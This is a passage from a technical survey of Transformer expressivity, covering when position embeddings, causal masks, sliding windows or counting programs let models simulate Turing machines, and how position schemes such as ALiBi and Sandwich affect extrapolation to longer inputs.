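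After the last symbol, the shares stop changing. The construction therefore gives $ a small positive score, 1/2^(t+1), at every step. This score has no effect while the mask hides $. Once the mask no longer hides it, no other symbol has a positive score, so the simulated network receives $ at every step until it halts.

A recurrent network for the even-number-of-a's problem shows how the recovered symbols are used. Let x be 1 for an a and 0 for anything else, and let σ cut numbers off below 0 and above 1. The hidden state is a single number that starts at 0, and its update is

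hₜ = σ(hₜ₋₁ + x) − σ(hₜ₋₁ + x − 1)

The state switches between 0 and 1 at every a. On "aab" it becomes 1, then 0, then stays 0, and the final 0 means that the number of a's is even. A masked Transformer can therefore solve the problem that the unmasked network of Pérez and colleagues cannot.

To simulate a Turing machine, Siegelmann and Sontag's network stores the tape in two numbers, one for each side of the head. In a simplified decimal version, the digit 1 stands for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. If the symbols to the right of the head are 1, 0, 0, the number is 0.311. The network reads the nearest symbol by computing σ(10x − 2), which is 1 if the first decimal digit is 3 and 0 if it is 1. It removes the symbol by multiplying by 10 and subtracting the digit, which leaves 0.11. It adds a symbol by adding its digit and dividing by 10. When the head moves, the network moves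 a digit from one number to the other.

These numbers need more digits as the tape grows, so the proof assumes unbounded precision. It also feeds whole vectors, including the hidden state and the shares, back into the decoder's input. A language model feeds back only the selected token, so those digits would be lost. This is a larger departure from practice than in the proof of Pérez and colleagues, whose decoder outputs only finitely many different vectors.

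Bhattamishra and colleagues also found that a Transformer needs the residual connection around the decoder's attention to the encoder, which adds the decoder's own vector to whatever it retrieves from the input. Without it, the decoder loses the results of its earlier steps, and hard attention over n input vectors can return at most 2ⁿ − 1 different averages. They tested this by giving small models a number and asking for the next five. The complete model made no errors, while the model without the connection scored zero and, when given 42, answered 27 five times.

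They argue from their two theorems that, since a mask and position embeddings give the same computational power, any difference in performance must come from "differences in learning dynamics". They still advise against replacing position embeddings with a mask, even though a mask alone did about as well in translation experiments they cite, and their own masked model copied longer sentences better.

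The theorems do not fully support this conclusion. The two kinds of Transformer are equally powerful when precision and the number of generated vectors are unlimited, but a trained model has fixed precision and a fixed number of layers, and it often has to answer immediately. Under these limits, one design may be able to perform a task that the other cannot. In the constructions, the decoder has one layer with position embeddings and two without, and the equivalence does not settle whether the second layer is necessary. Bhattamishra and colleagues also restrict the equivalence to complete encoder-decoder models, and note that it may not hold for a single stack of layers.

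### A decoder that feeds back only tokens

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* gives a proof whose setup is closer to a language model. The Transformer is a decoder that takes the input as its prompt and feeds back ordinary tokens, and its precision grows only logarithmically with the total number of tokens. The proof covers polynomial-time Turing machines and works with or without position embeddings.

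As in the construction of Pérez and colleagues, attention finds the last visit to the current cell by comparing averages with different denominators: at position i, the network has only c/i for cell c. Here it gets 1/i from the mask and the start token instead of a position embedding, and removes the denominator with layer normalization. It normalizes the vector

(c/i, 1/i, −c/i, −1/i)

For cell 2, the first two entries are 1/2 and 1/4 at position 4, and 1/5 and 1/10 at position 10. Their ratio is 2 in both cases, so rescaling either vector to length 1 gives about (0.63, 0.32, −0.63, −0.32). The dot product of two rescaled vectors is 1 if the cells are the same and smaller otherwise; for cells 1 and 2 it is about 0.95. A second vector of this kind breaks ties in favour of the latest visit. The network does not need i itself, so it avoids the conversion that limits the theorems of Kazemnejad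 and colleagues.

The Transformer generates one token for each step of the Turing machine, the same rate as with position embeddings. However, the proof relies on a nonstandard design in which attention is hard, tokens cannot attend to themselves, and each layer can normalize a selected part of a vector instead of the whole. There are separate proofs of Turing completeness for softmax decoders, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists one with logarithmic precision.

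### How a moving window reveals order

A long chain of thought can outgrow the available context. One solution is a sliding window, where each new token pushes out the oldest one. Li and colleagues dispute the common belief that position embeddings are necessary. They prove that the window's movement can replace both position embeddings and a causal mask.

Their Transformer has a single layer, and its output depends only on the newest token and on how many tokens of each kind the window contains. A causal mask would not change the output, because the newest token can already attend to the entire window. Token order matters only because it determines which token leaves the window next.

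The model can identify which token left by checking whether each count is even or odd. Suppose the window is "aba" and a "b" enters.

| | Number of a's | Number of b's |
|---|---|---|
| "aba", before the step | 2 (even) | 1 (odd) |
| "abab", with the new b | 2 (even) | 2 (even) |
| "bab", after the oldest token has left | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) |

The model has just generated the b, so it can calculate that both counts would be even if nothing had left. The number of a's is actually odd, so the token that left was an a. Only one token leaves at a time, so exactly one count switches between even and odd. The full counts would also identify the token, but they can grow without limit, and the model would have to store them between steps. Two symbols give only four combinations of even and odd, which a finite list of states can record.

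Identifying the oldest token is enough for universal computation because, by an old result, Post machines can simulate any Turing machine. A Post machine has a finite list of states and a queue instead of a tape. At each step it removes the symbol at the front of the queue. This symbol and the current state determine the next state and the one or two symbols that the machine adds at the back. To imitate a tape, the machine keeps moving symbols from the front to the back until it reaches the cell it needs. Simulating a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s cells therefore takes roughly t × s steps and a queue of length s.

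In the proof, the window holds the whole queue except its front symbol, which has just left the window. Take the queue "abab" and the window "bab". The model has recorded that the queue contains an even number of each letter, and the window contains an odd number of a's, so the front symbol is a. Suppose the rule for a is to add "ba". The queue is then "babba", with two a's and three b's. When its front symbol leaves the window, "abba" remains, with two of each letter. Only the number of b's has changed from odd to even, so the next front symbol is b, and the model applies the rule for b.

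A Transformer can obtain the counts with ordinary softmax attention. All its queries and keys are zero, so every token in the window gets the same weight and attention returns the share of each symbol. The window also contains one marker, #. If the window holds "bab#", the shares are 1/4 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/4 for #. Dividing by the share of the marker gives the counts, 1 and 2. The feed-forward network works out which counts are odd and applies the rule of the Post machine. Each generated token carries its symbol and a label for the current state and the recorded parities. When the marker leaves the window, the model generates a new one.

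Li and colleagues incorrectly write in their 2026 paper that "all prior universality results" rely on positional information. Bhattamishra and colleagues, whom they do not cite, had proved Turing completeness without position embeddings six years earlier. They do cite *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, but count it among the proofs that need position embeddings. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, which appeared six months before the 2026 paper and has the same first author, correctly describes that proof as using none. A causal mask provides positional information in a loose sense, but the 2026 paper refers specifically to positional encodings. Its new result is that a moving window is enough even without a mask, for a model with a finite vocabulary and equal softmax weights.

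The result also depends on a window that can grow. The window starts at the length of the input, and each generated token includes a bit that determines whether the oldest token is dropped. Some growth is necessary because a window that always holds m tokens from a vocabulary of size V has at most Vᵐ possible contents. The next token depends only on those contents, so a model with such a window is a finite-state machine. Standard Transformers have no mechanism for choosing at each token whether to extend the window.

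The weakest step is computing parity. Li and colleagues assume precision that grows with the logarithm of the window length, and they do not give the weights of the feed-forward network that separates even counts from odd ones. In exact arithmetic, a ReLU network of fixed size cannot do this for windows of every length, because parity switches at each successive count and a longer window therefore requires a function with more straight pieces. The construction needs either a network that grows with the window or an operation beyond the standard ones. Li and colleagues suggest built-in arithmetic modulo 2 to keep the precision fixed, which would also solve the problem of network size.

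Finally, the simulation is slow because it reproduces the extra steps a Post machine takes to simulate a Turing machine. For a Turing machine that takes 10,000 steps on 1,000 cells, the Transformer generates on the order of 10 million tokens, while the masked decoder that attends to its whole history generates about 10,000. Li and colleagues leave open whether a sliding window without position embeddings has to be this slow.

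Position embeddings can reduce the delay. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* uses relative position embeddings to let each head attend to a token at a fixed distance, so one window can serve as several queues of different lengths. The short queues hold the symbols the machine needs soon, and the long ones hold the rest. With K attention heads in total and a one-tape Turing machine, each step takes a number of tokens proportional to s^(6/K). With 12 heads, that is the square root of s, or about 32 tokens instead of 1,000 in the example, ignoring constant factors. Precision also stays fixed. The comparison is not entirely fair to the model without position embeddings, because the distances in the embeddings depend on how much memory the computation will need, and the model with the growing window doesn't have that information.

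## Which assumptions decide whether position embeddings are needed

The theorems for and against position embeddings are consistent because they describe different models. Whether a model needs embeddings depends on what else reveals the order of its input, and on whether its attention and numerical precision are exact enough to use that information at any length. The encoder of Pérez and colleagues has no other source of order, so it needs embeddings. A decoder gets order from its causal mask, and with hard attention and slowly growing precision it can simulate any Turing machine without embeddings. With softmax attention, whether a decoder needs embeddings depends on finer details of the model. At fixed precision, even a rotary embedding does not make a single model Turing-complete.

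Two further results help separate these assumptions. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps the precision fixed but adjusts a relative embedding to the length of the context window. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses softmax attention and very few bits per number, but needs a larger model for longer computations.

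| Result | Source of order | Attention | Precision | Fed back | Turing-complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues, no embedding | none: the mask covers only generated vectors | hard or softmax | any | vectors | no |
| Pérez and colleagues, with embedding | absolute embedding | hard | logarithmic in running time | vectors | yes |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | mask over the input as well | hard | unbounded | vectors | yes |
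| *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* | causal mask | hard | logarithmic | tokens | yes |
| Li and colleagues | moving window | softmax, equal weights | logarithmic | tokens | yes, given a way to compute parity |
| Jiang and colleagues, no embedding | causal mask | softmax, scores times log n | no rounding | tokens | for languages where only symbol counts matter |
| Jiang and colleagues, with embedding | causal mask and a signal for chosen pairs of positions | softmax, scores times log n | no rounding | tokens | yes |
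| Li and Wang | relative embedding fitted to the window | hard | fixed | tokens | yes |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | absolute embedding in binary | softmax | doubly logarithmic | tokens | up to a time limit for each model |
| Qiao and colleagues, fixed precision | causal mask and rotary embedding | softmax | fixed | tokens | no |
| Qiao and colleagues, unlimited precision | causal mask and rotary embedding | softmax, bounded scores | unlimited | tokens | no, if the model must keep a fixed margin of confidence |

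### The mask, the feedback and the precision

Whether the mask covers the input explains the oldest disagreement. The encoder-decoder design of Pérez and colleagues needs position embeddings. Bhattamishra and colleagues keep this design but extend the mask to the input, and the model no longer needs them. Hard attention and unbounded precision cannot explain the difference, because the proof that the original design needs position embeddings allows both.

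A model that feeds whole vectors back as input can store a Turing machine's tape in the digits of those vectors. If it feeds back only tokens, it has to spread its memory over the chain of thought and use attention to find the right token.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* solves this problem without assuming any position embedding. It does assume a causal mask that covers both the prompt and the generated tokens and prevents each token from attending to itself. The theorem covers polynomial-time machines. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* lists the corresponding result for an unlimited chain of thought, with which hard-attention decoders recognize every language that a Turing machine recognizes.

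The construction also needs enough precision to distinguish neighbouring cells. It compares cells using a dot product, which is 1 for the same cell and about 5 billionths less than 1 for cells 100 and 101. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the second value to exactly 1, so hard attention would confuse the two cells. Brösamle and Eckstein make the more general point that the gaps between scores shrink as the sequence grows, so rounding can break such constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits. A softmax version would also need weights that grow with the context length.

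Their own construction writes each position in binary, with one vector entry per digit. Position 1,000,000 takes 20 entries, and any two positions differ by a whole unit in at least one entry, so their scores stay well apart. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They also show that a rotary embedding can supply the binary positions. However, the number of layers and the width of the vectors must grow with the logarithm of the running time, so each model works only up to a time limit.

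Experiments on Sudoku puzzles tested a prediction of this trade-off between size and precision. Small Transformers trained to imitate a standard search procedure failed once the chain of thought exceeded a certain length. Larger models handled longer chains, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. At least on this task, the theory that lets model size grow predicted the results better than the theory that lets precision grow.

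### C-RASP and counter machines

Hard attention makes it easy to find a single token, but ordinary softmax attention does not work that way. Jiang and colleagues therefore look for computations that softmax attention can do reliably at any length. They describe these computations in C-RASP (Counting RASP), a small programming language that gathers information only by counting earlier tokens.

A C-RASP program computes conditions and counts at every position of a string. The condition Qₐ is true wherever the symbol is a. The count #[φ] is the number of positions so far, including the current one, where the condition φ is true. A program may add counts, compare them with <, = or >, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The value of its final condition at the last position is its answer. The following program accepts strings of a's followed by the same number of b's:

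late := Qₐ and #[Q_b] > 0

accept := #[late] = 0 and #[Qₐ] = #[Q_b]

The first line marks every a that has a b somewhere before it. On "abab" the program computes:

| Position | Symbol | #[Qₐ] | #[Q_b] | late | #[late] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 2 | b | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 3 | a | 2 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 4 | b | 2 | 2 | no | 1 |

The string has two of each letter, but the program rejects it because one a comes too late. C-RASP can therefore detect some facts about order without position embeddings, because it counts only up to the current position, like attention under a causal mask.

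A softmax Transformer can run any C-RASP program. An attention head with equal weights computes the share of earlier positions where a condition holds, and the feed-forward network compares the shares. Jiang and colleagues idealize the standard design by multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the number of tokens, and by allowing the feed-forward network to use a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. The step is necessary because one extra a changes the share of a's by only 1/n, and the network has to detect this change however large n is. Ordinary ReLU units can imitate the step up to any given length, but no fixed set of them works for every length.

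With a chain of thought, a C-RASP program becomes an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and a token. At each step, the model writes the token of the first rule whose condition is true. If no condition is true, it stops and rejects the input.

These programs can simulate counter machines, which have a finite list of states and a few counters instead of a tape. In each step, a counter machine can test whether a counter is zero or positive and add or subtract fixed numbers. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that counter machines can compute everything that Turing machines can.

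They suit a model without position embeddings because the order of additions does not matter. The model writes one token for each transition the machine makes, and the last token determines the machine's current state. It can then work out any counter from the numbers of tokens:

counter = starting value + Σ (change made by a transition × number of times its token occurs)

A tape cell, by contrast, holds the last symbol the machine wrote there, so a simulation has to find the step at which the machine wrote it.

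For example, a counter machine can decide whether a string has an even number of a's by repeatedly subtracting 2. The chain of thought needs two tokens, "minus2" and "accept":

write "minus2" if #[Qₐ] > 2 · #[minus2]

write "accept" if #[Qₐ] = 2 · #[minus2]

For "aba" the model writes "minus2" once, which lowers the remaining count from 2 to 0, and then accepts. For "aaa" the remaining count goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where neither rule applies, so the model rejects. C-RASP cannot solve this problem without a chain of thought.

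Jiang and colleagues prove that the method works for every recursively enumerable language in which membership depends only on how many times each symbol occurs. A language is recursively enumerable if some Turing machine recognizes it. The simulated machine needs one counter for each letter of the alphabet and three more for its calculations. The theorem covers every recursively enumerable language over a single letter, such as the strings of a's whose length is prime. It also extends to languages whose letters come in a fixed order, such as a's, then b's, then c's, because a condition like "late" can check the order.

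The simulation is extremely slow because a counter changes only by fixed amounts, so a machine that stores a tape as a number needs many steps to shift the tape by one cell. For example, twenty binary cells can represent a number of about a million, and doubling it takes on the order of a million steps. Brösamle and Eckstein report that the slowdown is exponential in the Turing machine's running time, and that the bits of precision are proportional to that time. They still call this the only softmax result they know of in which one fixed network is Turing-complete.

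### Why C-RASP fails on palindromes

Counting is not enough when the exact order of symbols matters. A palindrome, such as "abba", reads the same in both directions. Jiang and colleagues show that C-RASP cannot recognize palindromes, no matter how long the chain of thought is, because it retains too little information about the first half of the string.

Suppose Alice has the first k symbols of an input, Bob has the rest, and Bob wants to finish the program's computation. Counts never depend on later positions, so Alice only needs to send Bob the value of each count at position k. If the program contains c counts, her message consists of c numbers between 0 and k, and there are at most (k + 1)ᶜ different messages. This bound still holds with a chain of thought, because its tokens come after the input and Bob can generate them himself.

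If two beginnings lead to the same message, the program gives the same answer for both whenever the same continuation follows them. A finite automaton with one state for each possible message can therefore give the same answers as the program on all inputs up to length n, and its number of states is only polynomial in n.

For palindromes, the automaton has to be much larger. If u and v are different beginnings of length k, then u followed by the reversal of u is a palindrome, but v followed by the reversal of u is not. Each beginning therefore needs its own state, so a two-letter alphabet requires 2ᵏ states. At k = 20 there are 1,048,576 beginnings, while a program with four counts allows only 21⁴ = 194,481 messages. A fifth count would be enough at this length, but for any fixed number of counts c, 2ᵏ eventually exceeds (k + 1)ᶜ.

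The negative theorem covers C-RASP but not all softmax Transformers without position embeddings. Its proof uses an earlier result about idealized Transformers that round attention scores to a fixed precision. With rounding, Alice's tokens fall into a limited number of groups with equal scores, so she can send a summary of each group. Without rounding, each of her tokens may have a different score for each of Bob's queries, and a short message may not be enough. Jiang and colleagues treat their softmax model as equivalent to the earlier one, but also say they do not require rounding. The proof is therefore sound for C-RASP but leaves open what their unrounded softmax model can do.

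Other models without position embeddings can recognize palindromes. The masked decoder in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* can do so with hard attention and logarithmic precision, since a Turing machine can check a palindrome in polynomial time. The sliding-window model of Li and colleagues can do so with softmax attention, given its parity operation, but its moving window is a source of information about token order that C-RASP lacks.

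### A position signal that makes C-RASP Turing-complete

To overcome the limit, Jiang and colleagues add what they call a relative positional encoding, which is a fixed set of pairs of positions. If the pair (i, j) is in the set, the model adds a constant to the attention score between positions i and j. In C-RASP, a program can then count just the earlier positions paired with the current one. The proof uses the same set for every Turing machine, so the set cannot contain the answers to a particular problem.

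The binary digits of j determine its partners. Removing everything up to and including the first zero leaves a shorter string of digits, and position k is a partner of j if the kth digit of that string, counting from the left, is 1. For example, position 107 is 1101011 in binary, which leaves 1011, so its partners are positions 1, 3 and 4.

The model uses this signal to turn the input into numbers. In the input "aba", the a's have the pattern 101. The model writes filler tokens until the total length has this pattern, which first happens at length 21 (10101 in binary). It can recognize this length by counting. There are two a's, two paired positions, and two a's in paired positions, so the paired positions are exactly those of the a's. The model then writes a marker and does the same for the b's.

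The number of tokens before each marker now encodes where the corresponding letter occurs, and C-RASP can count those tokens. A counter machine takes these counts as input, decodes them and carries out the rest of the computation. (The counting test ignores trailing zeros in a pattern, so it cannot distinguish 010 from 01. The published proof does not account for this, but a counter machine can ignore those zeros too.) With this signal, C-RASP with a chain of thought is Turing-complete for all languages, and so is the softmax model.

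The price is again exponential. For an input of 20 letters, the filler alone takes more than two million tokens.

The signal also depends on more than distance, so it is not relative in the usual sense. Position 107 is paired with position 3, which is 104 tokens back. Position 108 is 1101100 in binary, so it is paired with positions 1 and 2, and not with position 4, which is also 104 tokens back. Jiang and colleagues present their signal as a simple abstraction of schemes like T5's bias and ALiBi, but those schemes add the same bias at equal distances. The theorem therefore does not establish that T5's bias, ALiBi or a rotary embedding would make C-RASP Turing-complete.

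### The experiment with unary and binary numbers

The theory predicts that a model can do arithmetic without position embeddings if the numbers are in unary, where aaaaa stands for 5, but not if they are in binary, where the order of the digits matters. Jiang and colleagues tested this on prime numbers, powers of two, divisibility, greatest common divisors and multiplication. They trained small Llama-style decoders from scratch to write out the steps of a counter machine for each input, and counted an answer as correct only if every step matched. Training inputs had 1 to 100 symbols. The results are ranges over the five tasks.

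| Inputs and embedding | Length 1–100 | Length 101–200 | Length 201–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unary, no embedding | 99.90–100% | 99.96–100% | 99.70–100% |
| Binary, with their relative signal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary, no embedding | 64.4–95% | 0.02–0.40% | 0% |

Model size does not explain the failure, because the binary models without an embedding had six layers with four heads each, while those with the relative signal had one layer with one head. But the larger models also made many errors at the lengths they were trained on, so their problem was not only length generalization.

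The experiment supports the theory less directly than it seems to. For a binary input of 100 digits, the procedure in the proof would need more than 2¹⁰⁰ filler tokens, so the trained models must have learned something else. The unary test was also easier than it sounds, because the inputs were random strings, and a long random string of a's, b's and c's almost never has its letters in the order that a multiplication problem requires. The experiment compared one special signal with no signal, so it does not show how ALiBi, T5's bias or a rotary embedding would have done.

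### Can one fixed model handle every length?

The C-RASP results allow numbers inside the model to become arbitrarily precise. Li and Wang show that a Transformer with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed number of bits for each can still simulate any Turing machine, provided that the context window and the position embedding change with the length of the computation.

Like the sliding-window model without position embeddings, theirs simulates a Post machine and uses the context window as the queue. To apply the right rule, it must read the oldest token in the window. The position embedding adds 2 to one entry of that token's vector, 1 to the same entry for the newest token, and 0 for all other tokens. This entry serves as the attention score, so hard attention selects the oldest token. While the window is filling up, the newest token has the highest score, and the model adds blanks to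 the queue.

One layer with one attention head is enough. Lengthening the window leaves the weights the same and changes only which distance receives the 2. Li and Wang prove that such models with a window of length s solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s. The window therefore has to grow with the memory a computation needs, which may be far less than its running time.

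The constant size does not include the position embedding. Specifying one distance in a window of a million tokens takes about 20 bits, which are in the embedding formula rather than the weights. Li and colleagues point out that the embedding depends on how much memory the simulated machine will use. If the formula and the window were also fixed, the model would be a finite-state machine.

Qiao and colleagues require everything in the model to stay fixed, including the embedding. Their softmax decoder uses a causal mask and a rotary embedding, and rounds every number to q decimal places. They prove that no such model can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with an unlimited chain of thought.

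The proof first shows that the rotations repeat. If the model rounds to two decimal places, a full turn is 6.28 radians, and a pair of entries that turns by 0.10 radians per token returns to exactly the same angle after 314 tokens. Each pair has a period like this, so the whole embedding repeats after a common period C.

Now take the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1, with an enormous number of terms, and add C more copies of "+1". Each new token has more than 10^(2q) earlier counterparts with the same vector and the same rotation, which is 10,000 for two decimal places. There are two possibilities for what the new tokens do in the softmax:

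- Their exponentials round to zero, so the new tokens have no effect.
- Their exponentials are at least 10^(−q). The counterparts then add up to more than 10^q, the largest number the model can represent. The total counts as infinite, and division by it makes every attention weight zero, with or without the new tokens.

In both cases the output of attention stays the same. The same argument applies to every layer and every generated token, so the model gives the same answer to two sums with different values. The second case depends on how the model handles numbers that are too large, so a different convention would need a different argument.

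This result is compatible with that of Li and Wang, who change the embedding when the computation needs more memory. Qiao and colleagues describe another remedy, an agent that stores its work in an external memory and calls the Transformer repeatedly. In each round, one call reads the whole memory only to check whether the computation has finished. If it has not, simple tools find the current place in the memory and pass the short piece of text around it to a second call, which carries out the next step. Qiao and colleagues prove that such agents are Turing-complete even at fixed precision.

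They also compared an agent with a single response from the same model on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. On expressions with 30 operators, the agent was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate for the three language models they tested. These expressions are much shorter than those in the proof, so the improvement reflects the benefit of working in small steps, not the precision limit.

### Does the bound on softmax attention conflict with the positive theorems?

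Qiao and colleagues make a separate argument for models with unlimited precision. In a fixed model of the kind they study, all attention scores stay between −S and S for some constant S, whatever the length of the input. In an input of n tokens, no token can then have an attention weight above e^(2S)/n. With S = 2 and a million tokens, this limit is about 0.0055 percent.

A change to one earlier token therefore has little effect on the output at the last position. With several layers the effect is somewhat larger, because the change also reaches the tokens in between, but for a model with L layers it is still at most

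C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C is a constant that depends on the model. This goes to zero as n grows. In arithmetic, however, changing one digit changes the answer. The model therefore cannot keep a fixed margin between the score of the correct next token and that of its closest competitor on inputs of every length.

The model could still be right by smaller and smaller margins. Qiao and colleagues prove that a model with randomly distributed trained weights has zero probability of achieving this if the number of acceptable chains of thought grows slowly enough with the input. They leave open whether some choice of weights achieves it without these restrictions.

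Jiang and colleagues prove that softmax Transformers can be Turing-complete. This does not contradict the bound, because their model multiplies the scores by log n, so no single limit on the scores holds for every n. Replacing S with S log n changes the bound on a single weight to n^(2S−1). For S = 1 this is n, which is no restriction, since a weight can never exceed 1.

The factor log n explains only part of this. To count tokens, the model gives them all equal scores, and multiplying equal scores by log n leaves them equal. Here the model relies on the step function, which can turn a difference of 1/n between two shares into a clear yes or no. This breaks an assumption in the proof of the bound, that small changes in a layer's input cause only proportionally small changes in its output. Hard attention breaks the same assumption, because a tiny difference in scores can move all the weight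 from one token to another.

Qiao and colleagues give a different explanation. They mistakenly count the result of Jiang and colleagues among those that need a different Transformer for each input length. Jiang and colleagues state that their Transformers apply to arbitrarily long inputs, and the factor log n adds no parameters. Qiao and colleagues' description does fit the result of Brösamle and Eckstein, whose models grow with the time limit.

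Ordinary language models fall between these two sets of assumptions. They usually have neither the log n factor nor an exact step function, which brings them closer to the model of Qiao and colleagues. But they have layer normalization, which that model omits and which can enlarge very small differences, as in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

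## The case for encoding distance instead of absolute position

The basic argument for relative position embeddings is that a longer input contains new positions but mostly familiar distances. Even if no training input reached position 300, the word before a token there is still one place back. A rule such as "attend to the previous word" carries over to longer inputs if the model has learned it in terms of distance, but may fail at position 300 if the model has learned it separately for each position.

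Vaswani and colleagues found that learned and sinusoidal embeddings performed about equally well, and chose sinusoidal ones hoping they would also work on inputs longer than those seen in training. In later experiments, they mostly did not.

### How absolute embeddings fail on longer inputs

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained Transformers to copy English sentences of 5 to 12 words, then tested them on sentences of up to 30 words. One model had absolute embeddings, and the other had only a mask. The model with absolute embeddings never wrote more than 12 words. In training, the end symbol comes right after the last word, so it is token 6 for a 5-word sentence and token 13 for a 12-word sentence. Because no training sentence is longer than 12 words, token 13 is always the end symbol in the training data, and the model learned this as a rule.

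The masked model had no label for place 13, so it could not tie such a rule to one. It kept copying past 12 words, although its copies also got worse on the longest sentences. Bhattamishra and colleagues expected relative embeddings to generalize better too, but did not test any.

In their Wikipedia experiments, Press and colleagues changed only the position embedding of a 16-layer language model, keeping even the random seed the same. Perplexity should fall as passages get longer, because the model has more context for its predictions. The table shows how far past the training length perplexity continued to fall.

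| Embedding | Trained on 512 tokens | Trained on 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
| Rotary | 200 tokens | 100 tokens |
| T5 bias | 600 tokens | 800 tokens |

In a larger model with 1.3 billion parameters, sinusoidal embeddings did worse when the passage was just one token longer than in training. Since the small models differed only in their position embeddings, Press and colleagues concluded that the position embedding causes the failure. T5's bias was the best of the three, but in their implementation it made training at least twice as slow, which cancelled the time saved by training on short passages. They designed ALiBi to get the same benefit with almost no slowdown.

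### ALiBi's gains and the attention window

An ALiBi model trained on 512 tokens had a perplexity of 19.73 on passages of that length and 18.40 on passages of 3,072. A sinusoidal model trained on 3,072 tokens did slightly worse, at 18.67, and took 1.84 times as long to train. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, ALiBi's perplexity fell from 9.79 at the training length of 512 to 9.3 at about twice that length, and it stayed good up to 10,000 tokens. The fixed slopes seem to matter, because the model did not extrapolate well when Press and colleagues let training adjust them.

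However, part of ALiBi's gain comes from how Press and colleagues measured perplexity. They cut the test text into separate passages and scored every token, including the first few, which have almost no context. About 20 percent of the tokens in a 512-token passage have fewer than 100 tokens before them, compared with 3 percent in a 3,072-token passage. Longer passages therefore lower the average perplexity even if the model never uses tokens more than a few hundred positions back. Press and colleagues call this the "early token curse" and acknowledge that it explains most of ALiBi's advantage over sinusoidal embeddings.

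Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues removed this effect in *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (2022) by scoring only the last token of each passage and varying how much text came before it. They trained 12-layer models on 512-token sequences. On scientific papers, ALiBi's perplexity rose slightly with length instead of falling. They suspected that ALiBi's penalty simply hides distant tokens, so they compared it with a plain attention window, in which each token attends only to the most recent w tokens.

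| Length | ALiBi | w = 40 | w = 100 | w = 160 | w = 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.57 | 8.27 | 7.04 | 6.41 | 6.04 |
| 1,024 | 5.64 | 8.27 | 7.02 | 67.4 | 178 |
| 8,192 | 5.95 | 8.27 | 7.02 | 67.5 | 202 |

Narrow windows are as stable as ALiBi, but wide ones fail badly. In a model with several layers, information can travel further than one window, because each layer can pass it on by up to the window's width. Chi and colleagues measured how strongly each earlier token affects the prediction. With windows of up to 100 tokens, the last 512 tokens accounted for more than 99 percent of the effect. With a window of 160, it took 1,024 tokens to reach that share, which is longer than the model's training sequences. When they trained the model with the 160-token window on sequences of 1,024 tokens, its perplexity stayed at 6.2 up to a length of 8,192.

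The window is thus as stable as ALiBi but predicts less well, with a perplexity of 7.02 at 8,192 tokens compared with ALiBi's 5.95. ALiBi's mixture of steep and flat slopes therefore improves prediction over a single narrow window. But the objection still holds on the point that matters most for long inputs, because neither model predicts better when it gets more text than it had in training.

*Exploring Transformer Extrapolation* (2023) derives a general condition that fits this explanation. If b(r) is the bias at distance r, a model can extrapolate if the sum

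exp(b(0)) + exp(b(1)) + exp(b(2)) + …

converges. For an ALiBi head with slope 1/2, the terms are 1, 0.61, 0.37 and so on, and they add up to about 2.54. The ten nearest tokens account for more than 99 percent of this total, so before content is taken into account, everything further away hardly matters. The condition is only a rough guide in practice, because convergence depends on what happens at very large distances. A window of 320 tokens satisfies it, since only 320 terms are above zero, yet the perplexity of that model jumped to 178.

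### Turning the sinusoids into a relative embedding

The best evidence for encoding distance comes from a scheme that Chi and colleagues call Sandwich. They took the sinusoidal vectors p and, instead of adding them to the token vectors, used their dot product as a bias on the attention score:

pᵢ · pⱼ = Σₘ cos(ωₘ(i − j))

This bias depends only on distance. It is largest at distance zero and falls roughly like a logarithm, quickly at first and then more slowly. Chi and colleagues subtract a constant and scale the result differently in each head. The table shows perplexity on scientific papers, again after training on sequences of 512 tokens.

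| Length | Sinusoidal | Rotary | ALiBi | Sandwich | Kerple | T5 bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.8 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.27 | 5.22 | 5.16 |
| 1,024 | 1,070 | 16.0 | 5.41 | 5.05 | 4.95 | 4.91 |
| 2,048 | 1,784 | 33.8 | 5.58 | 5.02 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 8,192 | 44,100 | 111 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 4.90 | 6.74 |

Sinusoids fail completely beyond the training length when used as absolute embeddings, but work well there as a function of distance. Perplexity also falls beyond the training length with Sandwich, Kerple and T5's bias, though not with ALiBi. The scored tokens are the same at each length, so the drop means those three models use the additional text.

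The measurements also show that models with absolute positions go wrong on longer text by still attending to the edge of their training range. When a sinusoidal model trained on 512 tokens predicted token 2,048, its prediction depended strongly on the text around token 512. A model trained on 128 tokens showed the same dependence on the text around token 128.

Rotary embedding also makes attention scores depend on position only through distance, yet it did far worse than the other relative schemes, so encoding distance is not enough. The schemes that worked also reduce attention to distant tokens in a regular way, which rotary embedding does not guarantee.

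### Covering new positions during training

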